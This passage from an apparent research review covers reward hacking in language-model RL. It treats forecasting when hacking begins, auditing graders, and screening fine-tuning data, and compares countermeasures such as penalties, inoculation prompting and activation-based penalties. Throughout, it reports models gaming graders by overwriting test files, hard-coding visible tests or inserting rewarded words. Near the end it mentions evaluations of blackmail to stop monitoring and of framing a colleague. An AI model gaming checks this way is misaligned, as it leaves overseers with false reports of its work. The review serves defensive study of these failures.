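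Other runs varied the difficulty of the visible task, a short text that had to meet up to nine formal requirements, while secretly rewarding the word "silver". The word took over after 38 steps when the visible reward was given only for meeting every requirement, which the model almost never did. It took 47 steps when the only requirement was trivial, and 77 when there were seven requirements on which the model could improve gradually. The result for the trivial task differs from that of Lyu and colleagues, who saw no exploitation on easy problems, but the incentives also differed. The reward for "silver" was added to the task reward, so even a perfect text could earn more by including the word. A trick that fools a judge earns no more than a correct answer, so it offers little to a model that usually answers correctly.

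Deng and colleagues cite Li's finding but report that it doesn't hold generally in their own 325 runs on LeetCode problems. One starting model took substantially longer than another to reach onset, the step at which half the rollouts are hacks, even though it had a higher hacking rate. The starting models also differ in size, and probably in how often they solve the problems honestly, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the hacking rate. Runs from the same starting model also reached onset at very different times when the researchers changed the order of the problems, the number of rollouts or the learning rate.

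They therefore built SimHack, a simulator that forecasts onset for a complete training recipe. It represents each training problem only by the probabilities that a response is correct, a hack or something else, and doesn't model the network's weights. A forecast takes four steps.

1. The researchers sample the starting model up to 1,024 times on each problem to estimate the three probabilities.
2. At each simulated step, the program selects the problems that the planned recipe would use and draws responses at random from their probabilities.
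3. It scores each response relative to the others for the same problem, as GRPO does, and uses the scores to adjust the probabilities for every problem, including those it didn't select.
4. It repeats the whole run 100 times, which gives a range of possible onsets.

The adjustment works on log-odds. Let Δ be the change since the start of RL in the log-odds of a correct response, or of a hack, relative to the "something else" category. Leaving out a smoothing term, each step computes

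Δ_new = (1 + ηA) Δ_old + ηb

where η follows the learning rate. The term A strengthens or weakens changes that have already happened, and b adds new ones. Both depend on which responses the program has just drawn. The researchers fit the model to real runs to learn how strongly rewarding a hack on one problem encourages hacking on another. With 992 problems there are nearly a million such pairs, so SimHack doesn't estimate each one separately. Instead it gives every problem a short list of numbers for the influence it exerts and another for the influence it receives.

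In the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of Qwen3-0.6B and used it to forecast eight recipes for Qwen3-4B. They compared the forecasts with ten real runs of each recipe. SimHack's estimate of the median onset was off by 11.3% on average, less than half the 23.5% error of the five-run estimates mentioned earlier. SimHack did better largely because onset varies so much with the random seed. The five-run estimates were also compared with a median from only five runs, so even a perfect forecast would have shown some error.

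Both methods had an error of exactly zero for one recipe, which used a lower learning rate. Deng and colleagues assign the last step to any run that never reaches onset, so hacking probably never took over in those runs. Without that recipe, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%, so the comparison changes little.

The forecasts save compute only if a developer wants to compare many recipes. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, and one run of the larger model takes about 49. The initial sampling adds about a million responses, the same number that 20 runs of average length would generate at 256 rollouts per step. SimHack also needs reference runs, on the same problems, in which the model has already learned the hack. It can forecast when a known exploit will spread under a new recipe, but it can't predict an exploit that nobody has seen.

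The order of the problems strongly affected when hacking began. Putting easy problems first, a common choice, led to earlier hacking than many other orders did. Deng and colleagues suggest that this leaves the hard problems for later, when few correct solutions compete with a hack the model has already found. They used SimHack to choose four orders designed to delay hacking, then tested them in real runs. Onset came 96.6% later on average than with four ordinary orders, and the share of correct solutions before onset was slightly higher. The ordinary orders included the easy-first one, so the gain over a random order may be smaller. Sampling more rollouts per problem made onset earlier.

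### Comparing exploits and comparing recipes

Exploits in the same training run share a learning rate, number of rollouts, set of problems and supply of honest solutions. These factors largely cancel out, so propensity and acceptance determine which exploit leads. Deng and colleagues varied the factors that Lyu and colleagues held fixed, and found that these can matter more than the starting rate.

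When the training recipe is fixed, the starting rate does help predict when exploitation begins. In the main runs of Lyu and colleagues, the first exploit appeared after a number of steps roughly equal to 280 divided by its exposure. They used this relationship to forecast later runs, and in all nine runs where the predicted trick won, exploitation began within the range they had recorded beforehand. But the ranges were wide, such as step 44 to step 153, and in the runs with two tricks, exploitation always began earlier than the central forecast.

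Exposure includes the number of rollouts but not the learning rate, which is probably one reason the numbers don't carry over to other set-ups. The formula gives an onset near step 1,500 for "Tuesday", which had an exposure of about 0.2, but the word was in almost half the stories by step 100. Prime Intellect's learning rate was 100 times that of Lyu and colleagues, and a model can work a word into any story. Therefore, 1.92 is not a general safety threshold.

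A single starting rate can also combine exploits that fare very differently during training. In some of Deng and colleagues' runs, the prompt showed a few example tests, and the model could earn the reward by passing only those. At first, ordinary wrong solutions that passed the examples were fairly common and obvious hard-coding was much rarer, but hard-coding eventually dominated. This fits the earlier account of exploits that work on many problems, because a model can hard-code the expected outputs for any problem with visible examples.

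Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, kept the training recipe fixed and varied the exploit. They trained Qwen3-4B against a judge that scored responses on a list of criteria, and added a bonus for one feature at a time, such as self-praise or certain words. In six of eight settings the model learned to exploit the bonus, starting between step 68 and step 478. They then checked whether good responses contained the feature more often than bad ones in the first 60 steps. Within each of their two datasets, hacking began earlier when the feature was more strongly associated with good responses. RL that rewards good responses would then also make the feature more common, before the model starts exploiting it for the bonus. Six runs are too few to establish this, but the measurement takes little compute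 and needs only the beginning of a run.

### Sampling the starting model

A developer can combine these methods to test their own model, starting by sampling many of its responses to the problems planned for RL. The prompt and sampling temperature should match those of the RL run, since temperature can change how often a model hacks. After contaminated fine-tuning and RL, for example, Khalifa and colleagues' Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked in 96.3% of responses when it always chose the most likely token, but in 85.0% at a temperature of 1.

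If the sample contains no hacks, the true rate may still be high enough to matter. At a rate of p, the chance of seeing no hacks in n independent responses is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence, about 3/n. The table applies this to a run of 300 steps with 256 rollouts each, assuming the rate never rises.

| Responses without a hack | Highest plausible rate | Hacks per step | Hacks in the run |
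|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.77 | 230 |
| 4,000 | 0.075% | 0.19 | 58 |
| 40,000 | 0.0075% | 0.02 | 6 |
| 230,400 | 0.0013% | 0.003 | 1 |

Finding no hacks in 4,000 responses was reassuring for Lyu and colleagues, because an exposure of 0.19 is a tenth of the lowest that led to exploitation in their runs. The same result would not be reassuring with Prime Intellect's settings, where "Tuesday" had about the same exposure and had nearly taken over after 100 steps. To be confident that the expected number of hacks in the whole run is no more than one, a developer would have to sample three times as many responses as the run will generate.

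The formula also assumes that the responses are independent, but the 4,000 responses came from 250 problems with 16 responses each. If a model hacks on only one problem in 200, there is a 29% chance that a random set of 250 contains no such problem, and extra responses to the same problems wouldn't help. One response to each of 4,000 problems would be a safer sample. For deployed models, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each prompt in a small set is to produce a bad response, then extrapolates from the riskiest prompts to the larger number that users will send. A similar calculation might work for training problems if the small set is representative.

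EleutherAI tried to estimate hacking rates too low to measure by ordinary sampling. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of GPT-OSS 20B on exploits without reasoning, then had it write reasoning that led to exploits. They gave the original model the first few words of this reasoning and let it continue. They weighted each resulting hack by how likely the original model was to write that opening compared with the copy. This method, called importance sampling, in theory gives the correct average hacking rate.

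The estimates were 100 to 100,000 times too low while hacks were rare. The method assumes that a model reasons about an exploit before using it, but early exploits often looked accidental. At one early checkpoint, the reasoning before 35 of 56 exploits contained no words such as "cheat" or "bypass". The trend in the estimates did identify the exploits that later became common. However, the researchers trained their model with SFT instead of RL, and they mostly compared a model trained on exploits with one trained on unrelated data. A low estimate from this method can't show that an RL run is safe.

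### Asking for hacks and auditing the grader

The developer should then ask the same model to hack, in case it can but rarely tries, like EleutherAI's fine-tuned Qwen 3 32B. But success on request poorly predicts when hacking will start. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B for each rewarded feature, it produced blessing phrases 98.7% of the time, but in one of the two datasets it never learned to exploit the bonus for them. Success on request may better predict how fast a hack spreads once it starts. The model produced the required format in only 66% of attempts, and that hack grew unusually slowly after onset.

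Developers can measure the acceptance rate by auditing the grader. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, recommends writing deliberately wrong answers and running them through both the real grader and a stricter one. Answers that only the real grader accepts point to specific bugs, such as reading the first number in a response as the final answer or treating printed text as proof that a program works. Ray's own graders accepted 56% to 87% of the wrong answers, but he had written them to be buggy, so his test of math-verify, an open-source grader for mathematics, is more useful. Math-verify accepted 10 of 60 answers that the stricter rules rejected. All 10 mentioned the right value without stating it as the final answer, and some developers would count them as correct.

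A grader may reject every wrong answer only because it cannot parse them. In Ray's test, a tool that checks structured data rejected all 80 bad examples without parsing any of them. An audit should therefore also record how many answers the grader can parse and how many correct answers it accepts.

Hand-written answers cover only the flaws that someone thought of. Zhang sampled 16 solutions per problem from the starting model and flagged those that passed the original tests but failed a larger set. Problems with more flagged solutions tended to be the ones where wrong programs later earned rewards during RL (rank correlation 0.80). The share of wrong programs that earned rewards didn't grow in those runs, so this kind of audit can locate false rewards but can't show whether RL will amplify them.

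### Comparing matched models under RL

The developer needs short RL runs to show whether the fine-tuning data created a hacking prior, because neither sampling nor an audit can. The runs must use identical RL on three versions of the model: one without SFT, one fine-tuned on clean data, and one fine-tuned on contaminated data. The contaminated set can be the developer's actual data before cleaning. If a search finds no hacks in it, the developer can plant a known exploit in around 1% of the examples to measure how susceptible the model is. To make the clean set, the developer should replace each hack with an honest answer to the same problem, so that the two sets differ only in the hacks.

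| No SFT | Clean SFT | Contaminated SFT | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't hack | Doesn't hack | Hacks | The hacks in the data created the prior |
| Hacks | Hacks | Hacks at about the same time | The model finds the exploit anyway, so cleaning the data won't help |
| Doesn't hack | Hacks | Hacks | SFT itself made hacking easier, or the cleaning missed something |
| Hacks | Doesn't hack | Hacks | Honest practice prevented hacking, and the hacks undid the benefit |

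Each version needs several runs with different random seeds. Suppose three runs start from the clean model and three from the contaminated one, and three of the six hack. Even if contamination has no effect, all three hacking runs will come from the contaminated model one time in 20. With four runs per version and four that hack, the chance is one in 70. Four runs per version is therefore a sensible minimum. Detecting a difference in when hacking starts takes more, since even five runs gave Deng and colleagues only a rough estimate of onset. The runs by Lyu and colleagues took 4.8 hours on average, so twelve like them would take about 58 hours on one GPU.

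The contaminated version also helps the developer decide how long the other runs should be. If onset is roughly inversely proportional to exposure, a clean model that still isn't hacking after three times as many steps as the contaminated model took to start has less than about a third of that model's exposure. A run that ends without hacking should be recorded as "later than the last step", because treating the last step as its onset would understate the difference. If no version hacks, the developer should check that the set-up can detect hacking. Lyu and colleagues did this with a judge that accepted every answer not placed in the required box, and their model was exploiting the judge by step 150.

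A small model is only a limited proxy for a large one. SimHack transferred from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to a 4-billion-parameter one, but both belong to the same family and faced the same exploit. In Countdown-Code, models of similar size reacted very differently to the same contaminated data, so the final comparison should use the model the developer intends to train.

The last check is to test the trained models on exploits that appeared in neither the fine-tuning data nor the RL environment. Monitoring during RL should also cover more than the planted exploit, because models without contaminated SFT may find a different one, as happened in Countdown-Code. The clean model needs the same test after the same RL, since RL on a narrow task can change how a model performs elsewhere even if it never learns to hack. If only the contaminated model uses the new exploits, it has probably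 learned something broader from the demonstrations than the trick they contained, and closing that one loophole won't be enough to stop the hacking.

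## Preventing the seeding and limiting its effect

Developers who can't repair every flaw in a grader can still keep hacks out of the fine-tuning data, and they can change the prompts and rewards in RL so that a hacking prior has less effect.

### Screening the fine-tuning data

The outcome filter in Countdown-Code missed the hacks because it ran the test files that the hacks had altered. A screen needs a check that the response can't influence. In Countdown-Code, that means taking only the expression from each response and running the original test on it with the original numbers and target. This check computes the true reward. Khalifa and colleagues needed to run it only once on each of their 15,599 solutions to build the clean dataset that kept Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from hacking. Running it during RL would have meant checking 160,000 rollouts in every run, about ten times as many.

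Khalifa and colleagues compare countermeasures by the information they require. Cleaning the data requires an exact test of correctness, but only once, before training. A penalty during RL requires only a tamper detector, but it has to run on every rollout. Training on the true reward requires the exact test on every rollout, which they consider the resource-intensive case.

In Countdown-Code, a tamper detector can nearly replace the exact test, because every hack changes the test file, the numbers or the target, and comparing the returned files with the originals finds them all. The same comparison could have cleaned the fine-tuning data, including removing any response that solved the puzzle but also disabled the test. A filter based on the true reward keeps such a response, even though it demonstrates tampering.

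A file comparison misses more hacks on ordinary coding tasks, where a program can store the answers to the visible tests without changing any file. Detecting such a program requires hidden tests or a judge model. Suppose a judge catches 90% of hacks and wrongly flags 5% of honest solutions. On the Countdown-Code data, it would remove 168 of the 187 hacks along with 771 honest solutions, and hacks would make up 0.13% of the remaining data. Losing 5% of the honest examples does little harm, so a developer can have the judge flag anything suspicious. In the experiments with tricks for fooling a judge, no trick that made up 0.3% of the data became dominant, but this doesn't establish a safe level for other models and exploits.

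Commercial datasets are much larger than 15,599 responses. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on a model for command-line agents, describes SFT on more than 290 billion tokens. Having a judge read all of that would be very expensive, so it makes sense to run file comparisons and hidden tests first and use the judge only when their results are inconclusive.

Another option is to look at how a response would change the model. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026), researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with RL on tasks with loopholes and stopped early, at step 10 for mathematics and step 20 for code, before hacking took over. They then used gradients to filter out hacked responses and fine-tuned the model on the rest, which reduced hacking and improved true performance. Even a perfect filter for hacks can leave in reasoning about hacks or traits that pass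 through unrelated text, as described earlier.

Adding good data to a dataset without removing the bad data can hide a problem instead of fixing it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard test questions. But when a system prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string, which resembled the code data, a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. Training on up to 10,000 helpful conversations after the insecure code didn't solve the problem either. These experiments measured wider misbehaviour, not reward hacking, but they suggest that a test of a diluted dataset should include prompts that resemble the suspect examples.

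### Warnings and penalties during RL

If the model has already learned from contaminated data, the developer can try to suppress the hacking during RL. Khalifa and colleagues tested several ways to do this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after contaminated SFT. The simplest was to add a warning to the prompt. They used a mild warning, which told the model not to modify the test file and to use legitimate arithmetic, and a stricter one, which added that any trick to bypass the checks would invalidate the solution.

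Both warnings brought hacking below 20%, and faster than penalties did. But with the milder warning, the true reward levelled off near 0.4, about half of what the model reached after clean SFT. With the stricter one, it fell to zero. It is unclear why a warning should have this effect. A developer who tracked only the hacking rate would have considered the stricter warning a success, although the model had stopped solving puzzles.

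Penalties worked better. They cut the reward for a hack that passed the test from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. All three penalties kept hacking below 20%, with larger ones more effective, and the true reward improved throughout training. Hacking also fell on ordinary coding problems as the penalty increased, from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode. The HumanEval rate had been 3% before any fine-tuning, so even the largest penalty left much of the increase in place.

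A hack that earns less than an honest solution can still earn more than a failure, so GRPO can still reinforce it. In a group of eight responses with four honest solutions, three failures and one hack, ignoring the small reward for formatting, the hack's advantage is +0.33 if it earns 0.75, which makes it more likely, and −0.59 if it earns 0.25. But when the other seven responses all fail, the hack's advantage is +2.65 in both cases, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the reward. A partial penalty therefore discourages hacking on puzzles that the model can often solve, but not on puzzles it never solves. To remove the incentive on those puzzles, a hack must earn no more than an honest failure.

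In Countdown-Code, a developer could do this with the tamper detector alone, by giving no reward to any response that changes the test, numbers or target. Where detection is less certain, large penalties do harm because false alarms punish correct work. IQuest-Q1's developers penalise reward hacking during RL, but a model's diagnosis of a failure affects the reward only if records of the program's execution support it. If the evaluator was at fault, they don't train on the sample. Penalising detected hacks can also teach a model to hide them.

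Developers can also reduce the incentive to hack without having to detect hacks, for example by using SimHack to order problems so that hacking starts later. But the exploit still earns the full reward, so this may only delay hacking.

### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting, unlike a warning, asks the model to hack during training, in the hope that it won't hack when nobody asks. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested this with SFT in *Inoculation Prompting*. In one experiment, they trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 base model entirely on Python solutions that hard-coded the answer to a visible test. They told the model in each training prompt to write code that works only on that test, then evaluated it with ordinary prompts.

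The models trained with such instructions hacked less and solved more problems than a model trained on the same answers without the instructions. With two of the four instructions, the model solved more problems than it had before training. Wichers and colleagues think the hacked examples still taught it to follow instructions and write valid Python. Unrelated instructions, such as one not to use C#, worked much worse, so changing the prompt between training and testing isn't enough by itself.

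A simplified calculation suggests why the method might work. Suppose a model has one adjustable score for the hack and another for everything else. A training example that contains the hack raises the hack's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives the hack. If p is 1% under an ordinary prompt, this factor is 0.99. If asking for the hack raises p to 80%, the factor is only 0.20, so training changes the model much less.

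On this account, instructions that make the original model hack more should protect it better. Wichers and colleagues found this relationship in four of the five cases they tested, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. In the fifth case, the Qwen2 base model, none of the instructions made the model hack before training, yet they still protected it. Smaller updates therefore can't fully explain the protection. The model must also have learned during training to associate hard-coding with the instruction.

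Inoculation therefore ties the hack to a prompt instead of removing it. Khalifa and colleagues found this when they used inoculation during RL. They added a sentence to the prompt describing how to override the test, and their models hacked in nearly 100% of training responses. Without the sentence, hacking almost disappeared in both Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. However, the true reward dropped early in training and only partly recovered, possibly because a model that overrides the test on nearly every puzzle gets little practice at solving them.

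Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, trained Qwen3.6-27B on hard-coded Python solutions, using a variant of inoculation that mixes in clean examples. Inoculation reduced hard-coding from 96.3% to 4.9% under prompts that did not ask for hacks. But it left the model more likely to hack on request than before training. When the prompt contained the inoculation instruction or something close to it, the rate was 75.6%, compared with 31.5% for the original model given the instruction.

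So that users could not type the instruction, Africa and Holmes replaced it with a new token, which they removed before deployment. They first taught the model what the token meant using about a thousand pairs of answers, one with the unwanted trait and one without. With this method, the rate of hard-coding when the instruction was typed in English fell to 29.7% in Qwen and from 80.9% to 10.4% in an Olmo model, but only from 80.1% to 73.7% in Gemma. Africa and Holmes conclude that their method hides the behaviour without deleting it.

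They also tested a method that sends updates from the bad examples into separate parameters and deletes those parameters after training. In the Olmo model, it reduced hard-coding under the English instruction to 5.0%, but 49.9% of programs were correct, compared with 60.3% for ordinary inoculation with clean examples. The method failed on the Qwen model, which produced almost no correct code.

Users can also bring back hidden behaviour by accident. Dubiński and colleagues tested inoculation and found that prompts resembling the training instruction could trigger misaligned answers, even when the prompts meant the opposite of that instruction. The effect was weaker but still present when the training responses came from the model itself or included reasoning, as they usually do in RL.

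Inoculation has practical limits too. The developer must know what behaviour to ask for, and small changes in wording can matter. In an experiment on sycophancy, asking the model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct worked much better than asking it to "respond" as if it was. In preliminary results, longer training also seemed to weaken the protection.

It is also unclear how well inoculation would work on data that contains few hacks. Wichers and colleagues used coding data in which at least half of the solutions were hacks. Inoculating clean data did no significant harm, so a developer could add the instruction to every example. But if only 1% of the answers are hacks, the instruction comes before honest work 99% of the time, and the model may learn to ignore it. Adding the instruction only to the hacks would avoid this, but a developer who can identify the hacks could delete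 them instead.

Anthropic has nevertheless used the technique in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup against wider misbehaviour in Claude Mythos Preview, according to Africa and Holmes.

### Keeping the model close to its original behaviour

Another approach is to penalise the model for changing too much, which doesn't require describing or detecting the hack. Ordinary KL penalties do this under the prompt used for RL, where the model also needs to change to improve. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead train the model with one system prompt, such as one that describes it as a programmer, and penalise it for drifting from its original behaviour when there is no system prompt. They call the behaviour without a system prompt the default persona, and the method persona-preserving regularisation.

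They tested it on Qwen3-4B in the LeetCode environment where a response can replace the test function. After RL, they gave the model four prompts, one of which explicitly prohibited hacking. The accuracy figures below are averages over the four prompts.

| Training | Hacking rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 0% | 39.5% |
| GRPO alone | 41.8–54.7% | 44.0% |
| GRPO with a plain KL penalty | 0% | 40.3% |
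| GRPO with inoculation prompting | 23.3–45.1% | 39.1% |
| GRPO with persona-preserving regularisation | 0–0.2% | 44.2% |

With GRPO alone, the model hacked in 49.8% of its responses under the training prompt and in 53.6% under the prompt that prohibited hacking. A plain KL penalty and persona-preserving regularisation both prevented hacking, but the KL penalty also prevented most of the improvement in accuracy, while persona-preserving regularisation kept it. Their accuracy differed by only about four points, and the standard deviation between runs was up to 3.8 points for a single prompt, so the advantage needs confirmation. The difference in hacking between either penalty and GRPO alone is much too large for this variation to explain.

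The plain penalty worked even though, at the weight used here (0.05), the earlier formula for the best distribution allows heavy hacking on problems that the model rarely solves. The formula describes the end point of training, and these runs may have stopped long before reaching it. The penalties may have kept the exploit so rare in rollouts during that time that it earned little reward. Zhao and colleagues give a similar explanation for why their method suppresses hacking even under the training prompt. If this explanation is right, a model trained for longer might still learn to hack. The strength of the penalty probably matters too, since Wu and Tang used a KL weight of only 0.001 and their models hacked heavily.

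Both penalties use the original model as the standard of good behaviour. This worked for Qwen3-4B, which didn't hack in any of the tests before RL. But if contaminated SFT has given a model a hacking prior, penalizing changes from that model could help preserve the prior. A copy from before the SFT might be a better reference, although the penalty would then also discourage any useful skills the SFT had taught.

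When Zhao and colleagues taught Qwen3-4B a hack directly through SFT, their persona-preserving regularisation penalty mostly confined it to the training prompt, "You are a helpful assistant". Without the penalty, the model hacked in about 69% of responses under both that prompt and others. With the penalty, it hacked in 74.2% of responses under the training prompt and 10.7% under others. Because the model still hacked under the training prompt, the penalty is not a substitute for cleaning the data.

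The inoculation result also differs from the one in Countdown-Code, where hacking almost disappeared without the training instruction. Khalifa and colleagues described the exact exploit in the user's message, while Zhao and colleagues encouraged hacking through the system prompt. The models, tasks and earlier training also differed, so we can't tell which difference explains the contrasting results.

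### Penalising an internal sign of hacking

Wu and Tang looked for a sign of hacking in the model's activations. They wrote 80 pairs of similar sentences, with one sentence in each pair about taking a shortcut and the other about refusing it. In one pair, a worker whose score depends on closing support tickets either closes them without fixing anything or solves the underlying problem. They subtracted the model's average activations for the honest sentences from its average activations for the shortcut sentences, which gave a direction they could use to score new responses. They computed the direction from 60 of the pairs, and it classified the other 20 correctly.

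None of the pairs involved code, but the direction also separated hacks from other coding responses. A randomly chosen hack scored higher than a randomly chosen non-hack 97.0% of the time. Directions for verbosity, formality and code style did little better than chance. The method doesn't need labelled hacks, but someone still has to describe the kind of behaviour to look for.

During RL, Wu and Tang reduce the reward of any response whose shortcut score is above the average for its group. If z is the number of standard deviations above average, the most effective version multiplies the reward by

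1 − α/(1 + e^(−z))

where α sets the strength of the penalty. (They describe taking the activations at the last token of the prompt, which would give every response in a group the same score, so they presumably took them at the end of the response.)

Raising α from 1 to 2 cut Phi-4-mini's hacking rate from 84.0% to 24.9%. The formula suggests this is because a hack can still earn more than an honest failure when α = 1. Suppose half of a group hacks, with z = 1, and the other half writes programs that compile but fail. Without the penalty, a hack earns 3.5 and a failure 0.5. The hack still earns 0.94 with α = 1, but −1.62 with α = 2. As with the penalties in Countdown-Code, a hack that earns more than a failure can still spread on problems the model can't solve.

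| Model | Hacking, no measure | Hacking, with the penalty | LeetCode solved, no measure | LeetCode solved, with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 99.9% | 24.9% | 1.2% | 12.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.9% | 15.1% | 1.9% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.0% | 18.1% | 11.5% | 20.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.2% | 16.0% | 14.0% | 24.5% |

Wu and Tang measured the share of problems the models solved without access to the tests, so hacking can't inflate it. When trained without the loophole, Phi-4-mini solved 15.2% and the Llama model 6.8%, so the penalty recovered most of the lost performance.

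With α = 2, the formula takes the reward away from every response with an above-average score, including correct ones. In runs without the loophole, Phi-4-mini solved 15.0% of the problems with the penalty, almost the same as without it, although we would expect the loss of these rewards to harm training.

A penalty based on an ordinary judge came fairly close to matching the one based on the internal measure. Claude 4.5 Haiku classified each response by whether it exploited the evaluator, without being given a description of the particular hack. This penalty reduced hacking to 31.6% in Phi-4-mini and 23.6% in Llama. The internal measure brought hacking seven or eight points lower, but without repeated runs it is hard to know how reliable that difference is. A third approach, which removed the shortcut direction from the activations while the model was writing, left hacking at 72.3% in Phi-4-mini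 and 53.4% in Llama.

Overwriting a test function is an unusually obvious hack, so the direction may work less well on subtle ones. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) applies similar methods to coding agents. Its stated limitations are that it used one model and one main testbed, and that it fitted directions to a small number of responses because collecting real hacks was expensive.

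### Making hacking acceptable in advance

Models that learn to hack sometimes start to misbehave in other ways, perhaps because they have learned to associate hacking with bad behaviour in general. Inoculation prompts can weaken this association, but only if the developer controls the prompts used in RL. Training on documents before RL might also weaken it. In the earlier Anthropic experiment, documents stating that a model never hacks had a small effect.

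*Shallow Beliefs* tested this on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with the roughly 56,000 documents mentioned earlier, which argue that hacking helps developers find and fix weaknesses in their training environments. By ordinary tests, the model accepted the idea. It defended hacking in debates and under hostile prompts, and rated its own hacked solutions more favourably than the original model did.

The researchers then used RL to train the model to hack and measured its wider misbehaviour. They averaged ten scores, including whether it would use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system or frame a colleague to expand its own role. The documents made this misbehaviour worse. The four runs with them scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. A permutation test gave p = 0.008, the lowest value possible with so few runs.

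Inoculation prompts worked in the same environment, where models that learned to hack under them scored about the same as models that never learned to hack. Both prompts presented hacking as acceptable, but one became unreliable after training on the documents. According to *Shallow Beliefs*, Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation in their replication, so the benefit may also depend on the model and environment.

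Training on documents can influence what a model learns from later RL. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on about 19,000 documents claiming that reward hackers prefer to judge actions by their consequences. After the model learned to hack, it judged actions this way more often. Neither the documents nor the hacking had this effect alone. The researchers conclude that documents can create a new association more easily than they can override an existing one, such as the link between hacking and misbehaviour.

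The two sets of documents differ in other ways, so this explanation is tentative. The experiment covers only one model and one environment, and a larger or more specific set of documents might work. But it shows that asking a model what it thinks of reward hacking is a poor way to predict what it will learn from hacking.

### Comparing the measures

| Measure | What it needs | Effect on hacking | Effect on honest performance | Models tested |
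|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing hacks before SFT | Exact test of correctness, once | Near zero throughout RL | True reward of about 0.78 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
| Warning in the RL prompt | Wording that prohibits the hack | Below 20% | True reward near 0.4 or zero | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
| Penalty for tampering | Tamper detector on every rollout | Below 20%; from 38% to 15% on HumanEval | Keeps improving | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
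| Inoculation during SFT | Description of the hack | Lower, but returns on request | Largely preserved | Qwen2 7B, Mixtral, Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-4-31B, Olmo 3.1 32B |
| Inoculation during RL, Countdown-Code | Description of the hack | Near 100% with the instruction, near zero without | Falls, then partly recovers | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B |
| Inoculation during RL, LeetCode | Prompt that encourages hacking | 23–45%, compared with 42–55% | No gain from RL | Qwen3-4B |
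| Plain KL penalty | Copy of the original model | 0% | Little gain from RL | Qwen3-4B |
| Persona-preserving regularisation | Copy of the original model | At most 0.2% | Keeps the gain from RL | Qwen3-4B |
| Penalty on the shortcut direction | Sentence pairs and access to activations | 15–25%, compared with 75–99.9% | Mostly recovers | Phi-4-mini, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B |
| Judge-based penalty | Judge model on every rollout | 24–32%, compared with 79–99.9% | Partly recovers | Phi-4-mini, Llama-3.2-3B |
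| Documents that accept hacking | About 56,000 synthetic documents | Starts sooner, still reaches about 100% | – | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct |

The hacking rates aren't a fair comparison of the methods, because only some of the models had been seeded. In the Countdown-Code trials, contaminated SFT had seeded the model before the researchers tried to suppress the hacking. Zhao and colleagues, and Wu and Tang, tested their RL penalties on models without planted hacks. Those penalties could be less effective on a seeded model, which would produce more hacks for RL to reward from the start.
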